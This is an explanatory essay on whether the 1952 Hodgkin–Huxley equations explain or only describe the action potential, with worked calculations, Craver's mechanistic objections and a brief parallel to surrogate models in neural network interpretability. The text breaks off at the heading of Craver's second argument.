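# The Hodgkin–Huxley dispute and its lessons for replacement models of neural networks

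## What is the dispute about?

The Hodgkin–Huxley model is a set of equations for the electric current that crosses the membrane of an axon, the long extension of a nerve cell that carries its signals. Two Cambridge physiologists, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, published it in 1952, at the end of a series of papers on the giant axon of the squid. Solving the equations gives the action potential, the brief rise and fall of voltage that travels along the axon as a signal. Hodgkin and Huxley won a Nobel Prize in 1963 for the model and the experiments behind it, and most detailed models of single nerve cells still follow the model's form. Since the 2000s, philosophers of science have argued over whether the equations explain the action potential or only describe it.

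The dispute starts from two statements in Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 paper, *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, that seem to conflict. They took their equations and constants from experiments in which an electronic circuit held the membrane at a chosen voltage. They then calculated, without further adjustment, what a fibre would do when nothing held its voltage. In one fibre they had timed the impulse at 21.2 metres per second, and the calculation gave 18.8. The equations also gave roughly the right height and shape for the impulse, the right sort of threshold for setting it off, and the right interval afterwards during which a second shock has no effect. Yet in the discussion Hodgkin and Huxley warned that this success was "no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had had in mind for how the membrane lets ions through. In the next paragraph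 they claimed to have found "a sufficient explanation" of the same range of phenomena.

Hodgkin and Huxley had some reason to be careful. In 1939 they found that the inside of the nerve fibre becomes electrically positive during an impulse, and in 1945 they published four possible explanations, "all of which were wrong", as Huxley wrote in *From overshoot to voltage clamp* (2002).

### The membrane and the action potential

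A nerve cell's membrane is a thin sheet with salty fluid on both sides. Sodium ions are more concentrated outside the cell and potassium ions inside, and each of these ions carries one positive charge. The membrane potential is the voltage of the inside relative to the outside. *When mechanistic models explain* (Craver, 2006) gives a range of −60 to −70 millivolts for a typical resting cell. A round figure of −65 will do here.

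Two things push an ion across the membrane: the difference in concentration and the voltage. For each kind of ion there is one voltage at which the two pushes cancel, and physiologists call it the equilibrium potential for that ion. The further the membrane potential is from this value, the harder the push, or driving voltage. How much current then flows depends on the membrane's conductance for that ion, which is how easily ions of that kind cross. In symbols, with g for conductance, V for the membrane potential and E for the equilibrium potential:

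I = g × (V − E)

*Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (Zang, Hao and Cai, 2026) simulates a squid axon using standard modern equilibrium potentials of +50 millivolts for sodium and −77 millivolts for potassium. At a resting potential of −65 millivolts, a driving voltage of 115 millivolts pushes sodium inwards, while only 12 millivolts pushes potassium outwards. Sodium still hardly enters, because the resting membrane has almost no sodium conductance.

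The conductances change during an impulse. Hodgkin and Huxley treated the equilibrium potentials as constant and found that the sodium and potassium conductances depend on time and on the membrane potential. When the inside of the fibre becomes less negative (a depolarisation), the sodium conductance rises quickly and then falls, while the potassium conductance rises more slowly and stays up for as long as the depolarisation lasts. The dependence on voltage is steep. Over part of the range, a shift of 4 millivolts multiplies the sodium conductance by about 2.7.

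This creates a feedback loop that produces the impulse. A small shock depolarises the membrane, which raises the sodium conductance a little. Some sodium enters and depolarises the membrane further, which raises the sodium conductance again. Below a certain threshold, the outward flow of other current exceeds the inward sodium current, and the voltage drifts back to rest. Hodgkin and Huxley calculated that the threshold was about 6 millivolts above the resting level, but measured it at about 8. Above the threshold, the depolarisation keeps reinforcing itself, and within a few thousandths of a second the inside of the fibre is positive, at about +35 millivolts in a typical cell.

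At that point the driving voltages have nearly reversed. Given the equilibrium potentials above, the driving voltage is now only 15 millivolts for sodium and 112 for potassium. The sodium conductance is also falling (physiologists call this inactivation), and the slower potassium conductance is rising. Potassium leaves the fibre and the voltage drops, usually below the resting level for a while, because the potassium conductance takes time to return to normal. Until it does, and until inactivation has worn off, the membrane responds weakly or not at all to a second shock. Meanwhile, current spreading along the inside of the fibre has depolarised the next stretch of membrane past its threshold, so the impulse moves on.

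*What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?* (Levy, 2014) gives much the same outline, sodium in and then potassium out, and nobody in the dispute rejects it. The difficulty concerns the mechanism behind this sequence. Hodgkin and Huxley could measure the conductances but could not see what changed in the membrane when a conductance rose. They did not even know the membrane's thickness or composition. Biologists now know that ions pass through ion channels, protein pores that open and close and admit particular ions. In place of channels, the 1952 equations had three quantities, n, m and h, whose mathematical form Hodgkin and Huxley had chosen because it fitted their records and was simple enough to calculate with.

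### Mechanisms and models that leave them out

Whether such equations explain anything depends partly on what one expects of an explanation, and many philosophers of biology expect a mechanism. A mechanism is a set of parts and their activities, organised so that together they produce the phenomenon. In the best-known definition, which Levy quotes from a 2000 paper by Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, the parts are called "entities" and the product is a regular change from a starting condition to a finishing one. A mechanistic account of how the heart pumps, for example, describes how blood moves through the chambers and how the muscle contracts to expel it. The account must also include how the parts are organised, since the same chambers connected in another order would not pump.

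A phenomenological model reproduces what a system does without describing the parts that do it. Craver, who also uses the term "phenomenal model", calls such models complete black boxes. *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver, 2024) repeats a more exact definition from earlier work by David Kaplan and Craver, in which the model describes a mechanism's inputs, its outputs and whatever modulates it, but leaves out the relevant causal structure inside. Under this definition, a model that leaves out that structure is phenomenological however accurate it is.

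A surrogate is any model studied in place of the system it imitates, whether or not its parts correspond to anything in that system. Craver describes the minimal relation between the two. A modeller chooses some feature of the target system, such as how it turns inputs into outputs, and builds a procedure in which every input and output of the target has a counterpart. The counterparts must be related to one another as the target's inputs and outputs are, closely enough for the modeller's purpose. The procedure does not have to produce its outputs in the same way as the target.

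Whether a model is close enough also depends on the conditions it is meant to cover. The 1952 equations describe the short-term behaviour of an isolated squid axon. They include no process that restores the sodium and potassium that cross the membrane with each impulse, and Hodgkin and Huxley pointed out that a fibre that obeyed them would slowly run down. An isolated axon does run down, so the omission is harmless there, but it would matter for a nerve in a living animal.

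Ptolemy's second-century model of the planets is the standard example of prediction without explanation. In the model, each planet moves on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves round a larger circle, the deferent. The speed of that centre looks uniform only from the equant, a point away from the deferent's centre. With suitable sizes and speeds, the model predicts where Mars will appear in the night sky. But the circles do not exist, and they do not explain why Mars moves as it does. An astronomer who only compared predicted positions with observed ones, and found them close, could not have discovered this.

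Craver holds that the 1952 equations are in this respect more like Ptolemy's astronomy than like Newton's. He applies the comparison mainly to the variables n, m and h. It is harder to apply to the rest of the model, because sodium and potassium currents do flow through real membranes and the equations have a term for each. So some parts of the model may well be phenomenological while others are not, and much of the later argument is about which part matters most.

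### Three questions that get mixed together

Someone who says that "Hodgkin and Huxley did not explain the action potential" might mean that they never claimed to explain it, that their equations do not explain it, or that no equations of this type could. Different evidence bears on each of these claims.

What Hodgkin and Huxley claimed is a historical question, and the evidence is what they wrote in 1952 and said in later lectures and memoirs. Craver reads them as insisting that their model was not an explanation. Levy answers that the famous warning shows only one side of their attitude, because they claim a sufficient explanation immediately after it. One way to reconcile the two passages is to read the warning as being about how the conductances change and the claim as being about what follows from those changes. Even a complete answer to the historical question would leave the philosophical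 one open, because scientists can overestimate or underestimate what their own work has shown.

What the model achieved depends on the equations and what can be derived from them, regardless of what Hodgkin and Huxley thought. Levy deliberately keeps the two apart. He discusses Hodgkin and Huxley's opinions in what he calls an interlude, and later adds that his main aim is to say what they contributed to the study of action potentials. Judging the model's achievement requires specifying what needed to be explained. It could be the shape of the impulse, given how the conductances change; the change in the conductances; or, as Levy prefers, how many small molecular events add up to one smooth current across the whole membrane. A model might explain one of these but not another, and two people with different ones in mind can disagree for a long time without noticing that they are answering different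 questions.

The dispute is also about what any model must do to explain. Craver holds that it must describe the mechanism, at least when the thing to be explained is how a system works. Marcel Weber is more permissive. In *Causes without Mechanisms*, Weber (2008) counts the 1952 model as explanatory, although Hodgkin and Huxley's assumptions about the mechanism were false, because its generalisations continue to hold under interventions (changes made to one variable from outside, to see what else changes) and because it is modular, meaning roughly that one relation in it can be changed without disrupting the others.

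These answers are closer than they look if Siegel and Craver are right that one should first ask "explanatory of what?" Their example is the gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. Suppose Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer and it bursts. The law helps to explain the bursting because we can use it to work out how the volume would have differed if she had heated the balloon less. But the law doesn't explain why gases expand when heated, because it only restates that fact in symbols. That explanation has to come from the molecules. The first sort of explanation cites earlier causes of an event, and the second cites the parts that underlie a regularity.

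The distinction applies fairly directly to the axon. A particular fibre fired when it did because a shock took it past threshold, and according to the equations, a shock half the size would not have done so. The two sides disagree again about why a fibre responds to such a shock with an impulse of this shape rather than a slow drift back to rest. A critic will say that the answer depends on conductance changes that the equations describe but do not explain, while a defender will say that those changes are the causes being sought.

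The three questions are easiest to confuse when an answer to one serves as a premise for another. Craver's *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model* (2008) is an example. The model looks like an ideal case for the covering-law theory, an older theory on which explaining a phenomenon means deriving it from laws of nature and particular circumstances. But on Craver's reading, Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that their model was not an explanation. Either such a derivation is not enough to explain something, or they were wrong about their own model. Craver sides with them. The dilemma is fair, but it uses what two physiologists said to draw a conclusion about what explanation requires, so it should persuade only readers who accept the historical claim and trust the physiologists' judgement on the philosophical point. Craver had conceded two years earlier that historical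 evidence cannot settle whether phenomenal models *ought* to count as explanations, and he argued separately that knowledge of mechanisms gives more control over a system. Weber's case is open to the opposite mistake. Even if he is right about the standard and right that the equations meet it, it does not follow that Hodgkin and Huxley thought their model was an explanation.

### Why the case comes up for neural networks

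An artificial neural network is a computer program built in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by weights, which are numbers set during training, and combines the results into a new list, the activations, which it passes to the next layer. Anyone who has the program can read every weight and activation, whereas the workings of the membrane were hidden in 1952. But a large network has billions of weights, and a single activation seldom has a meaning that a person can put into words. Researchers therefore train simpler components, such as transcoders, to imitate a layer's output in terms that are easier to interpret, and they study these surrogates in place of the layer. As with the squid axon, the question is whether a surrogate that closely fits the layer's output also works the way the layer does.

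Zang and colleagues examined a version of this question using the Hodgkin–Huxley equations. They trained networks on currents and voltages simulated with the model, withholding n, m and h, and then checked what the networks had recovered. In one set of tests, with the voltage held at chosen values, they could decode m almost perfectly from a network's internal state together with the voltage. But the rates of change that the network implied for m agreed poorly with the equations that had generated the data. The result concerns particular models of a simulated axon, and the networks were imitating a nerve fibre, whereas a transcoder imitates a layer of another network. The test is useful because, unlike Hodgkin and Huxley, Zang and colleagues knew the right answer in advance.

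## How were the equations built, and what did their authors claim?

Hodgkin and Huxley had a mechanism in mind before they had any equations for the conductances. In the late 1940s they supposed that sodium crosses the membrane attached to a carrier, a fat-soluble molecule with a negative charge. At rest, the voltage would hold the carriers at the outer face of the membrane, and a depolarisation would free them to move and bring sodium in. Huxley used this assumption and guessed constants to compute several action potentials by hand. One of them travelled at 18.4 metres per second and looked much like a recorded impulse, although it made the inside of the fibre only 11 millivolts positive. Later measurements contradicted the carrier idea, so a false assumption about how sodium crosses had produced a fairly plausible impulse.

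### The voltage clamp

In an undisturbed fibre, voltage, conductance and current all change together, and each affects the others. The voltage clamp interrupts this feedback by holding the voltage constant. An amplifier compares the membrane potential with a value the experimenter has chosen and passes whatever current keeps the two equal. If sodium ions flow in, the amplifier removes the same amount of charge, so recording its current also records the current across the membrane.

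Hodgkin and Huxley adapted an existing method. In *A companion guide to the Hodgkin-Huxley papers*, Brown credits the amplifier to George Marmont, who worked with Kenneth Cole in Chicago, where Hodgkin saw it in the spring of 1948. Cole used one wire both to measure voltage and to pass current, which distorted the larger outward currents. Hodgkin had a version built with two wires, one for each job. The metal ran along the inside of the fibre for more than a centimetre and short-circuited it, so this whole stretch of membrane had the same voltage at any moment.

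That arrangement simplifies the arithmetic. The current in a normal axon has three parts: one charges the membrane when the voltage changes, one is carried by ions crossing the membrane, and one flows along the inside of the fibre. Holding the voltage constant in time eliminates the charging current after a very brief initial surge, and keeping it uniform along the fibre eliminates the current along the inside, so only the ionic current remains.

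In one of the papers that led up to the equations, Hodgkin and Huxley (1952) describe what happens when the voltage clamp depolarises a fibre by 41 millivolts and holds it there. A wave of inward current is followed by a steady outward current. As the size of the step is varied, the currents change smoothly, without the sudden jump at a threshold that occurs in a fibre that is free to fire. The threshold arises from feedback between voltage and current, which the clamp removes.

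The data were limited. Brown counts 41 numbered axons in the papers and finds that only 19 of them contributed to the figures and tables. Hodgkin and Huxley recorded most of them in the summer of 1949, and when they later found that a record was not as good as they wanted, they could not easily get another squid to make a new one.

### Separating sodium from potassium

A clamp record shows the total current but not which ions carry it. In *Currents carried by sodium and potassium ions through the membrane*, Hodgkin and Huxley (1952) set out to identify these ions by replacing sodium in the sea water around the axon with choline, another positively charged ion. When they lowered the outside sodium far enough, the early current flowed outwards instead of inwards, but it still rose and fell with the same timing.

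The constant timing is what makes a separation possible. Suppose that at one clamped voltage a fibre passes a current I₁ in normal sea water and I₂ in low-sodium water. Suppose also that the change of water multiplies the sodium current by the same factor k at every moment and leaves the potassium current alone. Then:

I₁ = I_Na + I_K

I₂ = k × I_Na + I_K

The sodium current is I_Na = (I₁ − I₂)/(1 − k), and the rest of I₁ is potassium current. The factor k comes from the beginning of the two records, before much potassium has started to flow. The sodium and potassium curves are therefore partly calculated, and they depend on the assumption that the two ions cross the membrane independently.

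The case for potassium was weaker than the case for sodium. When Hodgkin and Huxley changed the potassium concentration outside the fibre, the voltage at which the late current reversed moved less than it would have if potassium were the only carrier. According to Brown, only later experiments with radioactive tracers removed the doubt.

Conductance is current divided by driving voltage, but this calculation is useful only if current is proportional to driving voltage while the membrane stays in a given condition. Hodgkin and Huxley tested this proportionality with a double step. They depolarised the fibre, waited for the conductance to rise, and then jumped to a second voltage. The current immediately after the jump, before the conductance had time to change, fell on a straight line when plotted against the second voltage. Ohm's law could easily have failed for a membrane, so its use in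 the equations rests on an experimental result.

The sodium records also ruled out the original form of the carrier hypothesis. In that version, depolarisation releases negatively charged carriers from the outer face of the membrane, and their inward movement is electrically an outward current. Sodium enters only afterwards, once the carriers have unloaded and returned to pick up more. Hodgkin and Huxley had earlier made the outward current negligible by assuming few carriers that moved very fast. The clamp showed that the sodium current takes an appreciable time to reach its peak, which required more carriers or slower ones, and therefore a large outward current at the start, but they saw no sign of one. They wrote that this invalidated the detailed version of the hypothesis, but that sodium might still cross with the help of some other fat-soluble carrier.

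### The choice of n, m and h

The conductances rise and fall differently. After a depolarisation, the potassium conductance follows an S-shaped curve, hardly changing at first, then climbing, then levelling off. When the clamp returns the fibre to rest, the conductance starts to fall at once. In one axon, a depolarisation of 25 millivolts lasting 4.9 milliseconds raised the potassium conductance from 0.09 to 7.06 millisiemens per square centimetre (mS/cm², the modern name for the unit used in 1952), and both the slow start and the prompt fall are visible in the record.

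Hodgkin and Huxley saw "little hope" of calculating these curves from first principles, so they looked for a convenient formula that fitted. The simplest kind of change is first-order, in which a quantity moves towards its final value at a rate proportional to the distance still to go. Such a quantity moves fastest at the start, so it cannot produce a delay. They could have used a third- or fourth-order equation for the conductance itself. Instead they let a variable n follow a first-order equation and made the conductance proportional to its fourth power:

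g_K = ḡ_K × n⁴

dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

Here ḡ_K is the maximum potassium conductance, and α and β are rates that depend only on the voltage. If the voltage stays constant, n settles at α/(α + β), with a time constant of 1/(α + β).

Hodgkin and Huxley chose the fourth power as a compromise. The calculated curves still rose a little too early, and a fifth or sixth power might have fitted better, but they did not think the improvement worth the extra work. For the rates, they collected values from eight axons, scaled them to about 6 °C, plotted them against voltage and looked for curves that would pass through the points. They chose the function for α because it was one of the simplest that fitted and because it resembled a formula that the biophysicist David Goldman had derived in 1943 for a charged particle moving in a constant electric field. They put less weight on β, which is small over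 most of the range, and used the simplest expression that fitted reasonably well.

The sodium conductance needs something more, since it falls again while the depolarisation is still on. Hodgkin and Huxley considered describing it with one variable that followed a second-order equation, or with two variables that each followed a first-order equation. They took two variables because this was simpler to apply to their results. The variable m rises on depolarisation, h falls, and the conductance is

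g_Na = ḡ_Na × m³h

The variables m and h each have their own pair of voltage-dependent rates, which makes six fitted rate functions in all. At rest, m is small and h is about 0.6, so about 60 per cent of the sodium system is available but almost none of it is switched on.

In the physical picture that goes with this algebra, potassium can cross at a given spot only when four identical particles are all in the right position. If each particle is in position a fraction n of the time, independently of the others, all four are in position a fraction n⁴ of the time. (Brown compares this to the chance of drawing a card that is both a queen and a heart, which is 1/13 × 1/4.) *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels* explains that this fits the records because every particle has to arrive before ions can pass, but one departure is enough to stop them. Opening therefore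 starts slowly, while closing does not. For sodium, the picture has three particles that permit the flow and one that blocks it.

It is not quite clear whether the equations or the physical picture of particles came first. In their 1952 paper, Hodgkin and Huxley introduce the equations as formal assumptions and add the particles afterwards, "for the sake of illustration". In Brown's account, Huxley proposed the particles to deal with the delay. In their discussion, Hodgkin and Huxley refer to a mechanism they "tentatively had in mind" when formulating the equations. Most likely the picture guided their choice of equations, and they then declined to count the good fit as support for the picture.

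### A worked example

Take the potassium conductance at 6.3 °C and let v be the depolarisation in millivolts. Hodgkin and Huxley counted depolarisations as negative, so their formulas have the opposite signs. In modern form, with rates per millisecond, they are:

α = 0.01 × (10 − v) / (exp[(10 − v)/10] − 1)

β = 0.125 × exp(−v/80)

At rest v is 0, which gives α = 0.058 and β = 0.125. The resting value of n is then 0.058/(0.058 + 0.125), or about 0.318. With a maximum conductance of 36 mS/cm², the resting conductance is 36 × 0.318⁴, or about 0.37 mS/cm².

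Now let the clamp depolarise the membrane by 50 millivolts. The rates change immediately, to α = 0.407 and β = 0.067, but n does not. It starts from 0.318 and heads for 0.407/(0.407 + 0.067) = 0.859, with a time constant of 1/0.474, or about 2.1 milliseconds. At a time t after the step (in milliseconds),

n = 0.859 − 0.541 × exp(−t/2.1)

and the conductance follows from the fourth power:

| Time after the step (ms) | n | Potassium conductance (mS/cm²) |
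|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.318 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.432 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.522 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.649 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 0.808 | 15.4 |
| much later | 0.859 | 19.6 |

After one millisecond n has risen 38 per cent of the way to its final value, but the conductance has risen only 12 per cent, because n⁴ grows at 4n³ times the rate of n. At the start n rises fastest, but n³ is only about 0.03, so the conductance climbs at only 1.2 mS/cm² per millisecond. Just before two milliseconds n has slowed to 40 per cent of its initial speed, but n³ has grown more than eightfold, so the conductance climbs at its maximum rate, 3.9 mS/cm² per millisecond. This early acceleration gives the conductance the S-shaped curve seen in the records.

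The conductance falls without this delay. When the clamp returns the membrane to rest, n is high and far from its resting value, so n³ and the rate at which n changes both start at their largest. The conductance drops from 19.6 to about 12.5 in the first millisecond, even though the time constant of n is longer at the resting voltage (5.5 milliseconds).

The example can be checked against a single axon, which Hodgkin and Huxley depolarised by 51 millivolts. When they fitted its record directly, they got a final n of 0.859 and a time constant of 2.05 milliseconds. Its conductance levelled off at 13.3 mS/cm², well below the example's 19.6, because they had taken its maximum to be about 24. The general formulas therefore predict this axon's timing well, but the size of the conductance depends on the axon.

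For the same 50-millivolt step, the sodium formulas give time constants of about 0.34 milliseconds for m and 1.1 milliseconds for h, so m nearly finishes rising before h has fallen far. The product m³h climbs from near zero to a peak of about 0.17 at 0.8 milliseconds. It is below 0.04 by 3 milliseconds, when potassium conductance has risen about halfway. This timing produces the order of events in the impulse.

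### The equation for the total current

The full equation adds up the current through one square centimetre of membrane. Written with outward current as positive, it is:

I = C × dV/dt + ḡ_K n⁴ (V − E_K) + ḡ_Na m³h (V − E_Na) + ḡ_L (V − E_L)

The four terms are the current that charges the membrane, the potassium current, the sodium current, and a small leak that chloride and other ions carry. They do not all have the same standing:

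| Part of the equation | Standing |
|---|---|
| Addition of the four currents | Physical law (conservation of charge), for a circuit in which the four routes lie side by side; the clamp experiments supported that layout |
| C × dV/dt | Physical law for an ideal capacitor; the value of C, about 1 microfarad per square centimetre, is a direct measurement |
| V − E_K and V − E_Na | Physical law for why each ion has an equilibrium potential; direct measurement for the values and for the straight-line relation to current |
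| ḡ_K and ḡ_Na | Direct measurement of large conductances, with an extrapolation to the maximum |
| n⁴ and m³h | Fitted functions; the powers are a choice |
| The six rates α and β | Fitted functions of voltage |
| ḡ_L (V − E_L) | Direct measurement, not very accurate, and variable from fibre to fibre |

Even the maximum conductances involved some judgement. The potassium conductance was still rising slowly at the largest depolarisations, so Hodgkin and Huxley set its maximum about 20 per cent above the value at 100 millivolts, an assumption they called "somewhat arbitrary". This made little difference to the impulse, which does not go much above 100 millivolts.

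The fitted parts of the equation produce most of the behaviour that is specific to nerve. If n, m and h were constant, the equation would describe a leaky capacitor, and the effect of a shock of any size would die away. The physical laws in the equation apply equally to such a capacitor and to an axon. Whether the model explains the impulse therefore depends mainly on the parts that Hodgkin and Huxley fitted to their curves.

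### What the equations predicted

Hodgkin and Huxley first tested their fitting by checking whether the complete equation reproduced the currents from the clamp experiments. It did, except that the delay in the outward current was too short at large depolarisations. They then took the more demanding step of letting the voltage vary and calculating what the membrane would do when each change in V altered the rates, the rates altered n, m and h, and these altered V again.

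The Cambridge computer was out of service for six months, so Huxley did the calculations on a hand-cranked mechanical calculator. Brown reports that an action potential in which the whole membrane fires at once took about eight hours, and one that travels took three weeks. For the travelling impulse, Huxley had to guess a speed and work through the equations from the foot of the impulse. If the guess was wrong, the calculated voltage diverged towards plus or minus infinity. The voltage returned to rest at only one speed, which was the predicted speed. This prediction also depends on the thickness of the fibre and the resistance of its contents, which Hodgkin and Huxley had measured on the fibre they used for comparison. In 1955 Cole and colleagues used an electronic computer to repeat the calculation for a membrane firing all at once, which was the first independent check of Huxley's arithmetic.

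Several of the results can be set against measurements:

| Quantity | Calculated | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the impulse, 18.5 °C | 18.8 m/s | 21.2 m/s |
| Threshold, about 6 °C | about 6 mV | about 8 mV |
| Total conductance at its peak | 31 to 53 mS/cm², depending on conditions | about 40 mS/cm² |
| Apparent inductance of the resting membrane | 0.39 henry | 0.2 henry |

The calculated speed is about 11 per cent too low. Cole and Howard Curtis measured the conductance in 1939, well before anyone had separated the sodium current from the potassium current. The calculated conductance also followed the timing of their record, beginning to rise after the voltage does and returning to normal late. The inductance describes how the membrane resists sudden changes in current. It had puzzled Cole because the membrane has no coils, and in the model it results from the slow changes in n and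 h.

The model also reproduces behaviour that was not used to fit it and is odd enough to be a good test. If a current holds the inside of a fibre 30 millivolts more negative than usual for some time and then stops, the model fires, though nothing has depolarised it. Real axons do the same. In the equations, the long negative period lowers n and raises h, so when the voltage returns to its resting level, the potassium current is smaller than usual and the sodium current exceeds it. The model also gives no impulse if the stimulating current rises slowly enough, an effect Hodgkin and Huxley had not measured in their own fibres. When they multiplied all six rates by the same factor to represent warming from 6 to 18.5 °C, the model's impulse shortened much as the axon's does. The model's totals for sodium gained and potassium lost in an impulse also agreed well with tracer measurements.

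Hodgkin and Huxley pointed out that adjusting the constants to get this agreement would have been hard even if they had wanted to, because in most cases nobody could predict how changing one equation would affect the final solution. That was a fair point in 1952, when each attempt took a day or several weeks. However, the predictions were for the same kind of fibre in the same laboratory conditions, and one of the axons that supplied clamp curves also supplied the action potentials for comparison. The success shows that the conductance changes measured at a held voltage also apply when the voltage is free to change. Hodgkin and Huxley thought that other nerves might well work in the same general way, but with some very different constants.

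They also listed where the model went wrong:

- The voltage drops too little in the first tenth of a millisecond after a shock. They blamed the assumption that the membrane is a perfect capacitor.
- The peak of the impulse is too sharp, the falling phase has a small hump, and it ends too abruptly.
- Too little sodium is exchanged between the inside and the outside during an impulse.
- Too much potassium is exchanged.

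Hodgkin and Huxley attributed the sharp peak and the shortage of sodium exchange to a fault they already knew about, that the fourth power lets the potassium conductance rise rather too early. They checked this with the impulse that follows a long negative period, in which n starts lower, so the potassium conductance takes longer to rise. That calculated impulse was taller and rounder, and more sodium was exchanged. They had "no satisfactory explanation" for the potassium discrepancy, but suspected a connection with the potassium equilibrium potential, which had already moved less than theory required. The agreement on threshold may also be slightly weaker than the table suggests. In an earlier experiment at 23 °C they had measured about 15 millivolts, where the model would still have given about 6, though that fibre had been in storage for five hours.

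### What Hodgkin and Huxley said they had shown

Hodgkin and Huxley knew this record when they wrote the warning and the claim from which the dispute starts. They warned readers not to take the agreement as evidence that the equations are more than "an empirical description of the time-course of the changes in permeability". (Permeability here is roughly what the conductances measure.) They reasoned that equations of very different form could no doubt have described the clamp data equally well, and would probably have predicted the membrane's behaviour equally well too. The predictions therefore cannot show that the particles exist.

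Hodgkin and Huxley considered it "established" that the permeability changes themselves, of the fairly simple kind they had deduced from the voltage clamp, were "a sufficient explanation" of the phenomena their equations reproduced.

The warning is sound, because equations that assumed no particles but gave the same conductances at every voltage and time would produce exactly the same impulse. Hodgkin and Huxley could have used a higher power for n, for example, or a single second-order variable for sodium. They did not compute a full action potential with any such alternative, so "probably" is the right word for their claim about what rival equations would predict. The argument does not weaken their positive claim, since any rival equations would have to give at least approximately the same conductance changes to fit the clamp data.

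Hodgkin and Huxley's wording elsewhere supports this reading of the two paragraphs. When they ask whether other tissues work like the squid axon, they write that "the basic mechanism of conduction" may be the same as their equations imply. In the warning, they say the equations fail to support the mechanism "of permeability change". They seem to have used "mechanism" for two different things. Their summary concludes without any hedge that the axon's responses "are due to" reversible changes in sodium and potassium permeability. They made these causal claims while also calling their equations empirical.

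Hodgkin and Huxley drew a few physical conclusions directly from the data, without relying on the fit of n, m and h. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* describes their account as "purely mathematical", with no commitment to the structures that change the membrane's permeability. That description is right about the equations but too strong for their paper as a whole.

One argument starts from how steeply sodium conductance depends on voltage. If the conductance depends on how many charged particles are on one side of the membrane, statistical physics predicts how that number changes with voltage. For particles with a single charge, the proportion on that side changes by a factor of about 2.7 for every 25 millivolts, as long as few particles are there. Sodium conductance changes by the same factor for every 4 millivolts, so about six charges must move across the membrane,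 either on one highly charged particle or on six singly charged particles that must all be in place at the same time. Hodgkin and Huxley thought it "difficult to escape the conclusion" that some part of the membrane moves and behaves as though it had a large charge.

Charges that move within the membrane are themselves a current, but Hodgkin and Huxley had not detected one, although they would have noticed anything above a few per cent of the maximum sodium current. So there could not be many of these moving parts, and a number of sodium ions must cross at each place where one of them acts. This is an inference about hidden structure, although the paper is famous for avoiding such inferences. It needs only the measured steepness, the missing current and some general physics, whereas the particle counts of four and three depend on a choice of power that Hodgkin and Huxley called a simplification.

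Hodgkin and Huxley found other evidence only suggestive. Temperature strongly affected how fast the sodium conductance rose but had little effect on how high it went, which would make sense if temperature changes how quickly the particles move into place. The steady value of h varied with voltage according to the same formula that describes how charged particles are distributed between the two sides of a membrane. They called that result "encouraging", but added that a physical theory of this sort would need further ad hoc assumptions to give the right rates for h.

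Hodgkin and Huxley later sounded more disappointed than they had in 1952, and in their Nobel lectures they were more critical of what the equations had accomplished. Brown, drawing on Hodgkin's 1992 autobiography, says that they had wanted a mechanistic model, failed to find one that fit, and settled for equations without a mechanism, which still bothered Hodgkin decades later. Brown also calls the gating particles a leap of genius, which is compatible with this account if the particles were a brilliant way of finding equations but not an established mechanism in 1952.

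Huxley's recollections half a century later are harder to reconcile with the 1952 paper. He remembered that the final clamp results had clearly shown that ions do not cross attached to fat-soluble carriers, and that he and Hodgkin had interpreted their results by assuming channels that open and close with the voltage. In 1952, however, they rejected only one detailed version of the carrier idea and left the general idea open. The particles they proposed let sodium through when occupying certain sites, much as a channel would, but they presented this as one hypothesis among others. Biologists had found the channels by the time Huxley wrote, so he may well have remembered his earlier view as firmer than it was. The paper is better evidence of what the two men claimed in 1952. Its caution agrees with the lesson Huxley drew from his early carrier calculations, that a simulation with plausible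 results is not evidence that the theory behind it is correct.

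## Why does Craver deny that the equations explain?

Craver set out his case in the 2006 paper, in *Explaining the Brain* (2007), and in the 2008 paper on physical law. He wants an explanation in terms of parts, which he calls constitutive explanation. He accepts that the model is useful but denies that this makes it an explanation. In 2006 he wrote that the equations let neuroscientists predict how currents will change in an experiment and infer quantities that nobody has measured. They also constrain any proposed mechanism, which has to produce conductance changes with the same timing.

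He relies on four terms for how far a model has got:

| Term | Meaning | Hodgkin–Huxley instance |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism sketch | A description of a mechanism with gaps where parts or activities are unknown | What physiologists knew in 1952: the membrane's permeability changes, in some unknown way, and ions then flow towards their equilibrium potentials |
| Filler term | A word that stands for an activity without giving any detail of it | "Channel", as physiologists used the word in the 1960s |
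| How-possibly model | A conjecture about parts that could produce the phenomenon, without adequate evidence that they do | The three activating particles and one inactivating particle for sodium |
| How-actually model | A description of the parts, activities and organisation that really do produce it | The later account of protein channels that change shape with the voltage |

The terms "sketch" and "how-possibly model" belong to two different scales, completeness and evidence. Researchers improve a sketch by filling its gaps, but a how-possibly model may have no gaps and still lack evidence. For example, someone could describe the gating particles in great detail without having any more reason to believe they exist.

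Craver does not number his arguments, but there are five, and they do not all have the same target.

### 1. Deriving a phenomenon from laws does not explain it

The 2008 paper is aimed at the covering-law theory, and Craver objects that a phenomenon can follow from laws without anyone having explained it. The examples are in the 2006 paper. A falling barometer lets a sailor predict a storm, and a good model of a rooster's daily rhythm would predict the sunrise, but neither the barometer nor the rooster brings about what it predicts. Balmer's formula is an example from physics. It gives the wavelengths, in ångströms, of certain lines in the light of glowing hydrogen:

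λ = 3645.6 × n²/(n² − 4)

Here n is a whole number above 2, not the gating variable. Setting n to 3 gives 6,562 ångströms, the wavelength of hydrogen's red line. The formula is accurate, but it doesn't explain why hydrogen emits light at these wavelengths. Craver thinks the 1952 model fails as an explanation in the same way, although Hodgkin and Huxley derived a long list of features from it.

The examples show that some derivations do not explain, but not that Hodgkin and Huxley's is one of them. The barometer is a poor parallel because a barometer does not cause storms, whereas sodium entering a fibre does raise its voltage. Balmer's formula is a closer parallel, since Hodgkin and Huxley, like Balmer, chose terms (n⁴ and m³h) that fitted the records. But an objection based on this similarity concerns the fitted parts of the model, and it needs a separate argument about them.

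### 2. An equation does not indicate which variable is the cause

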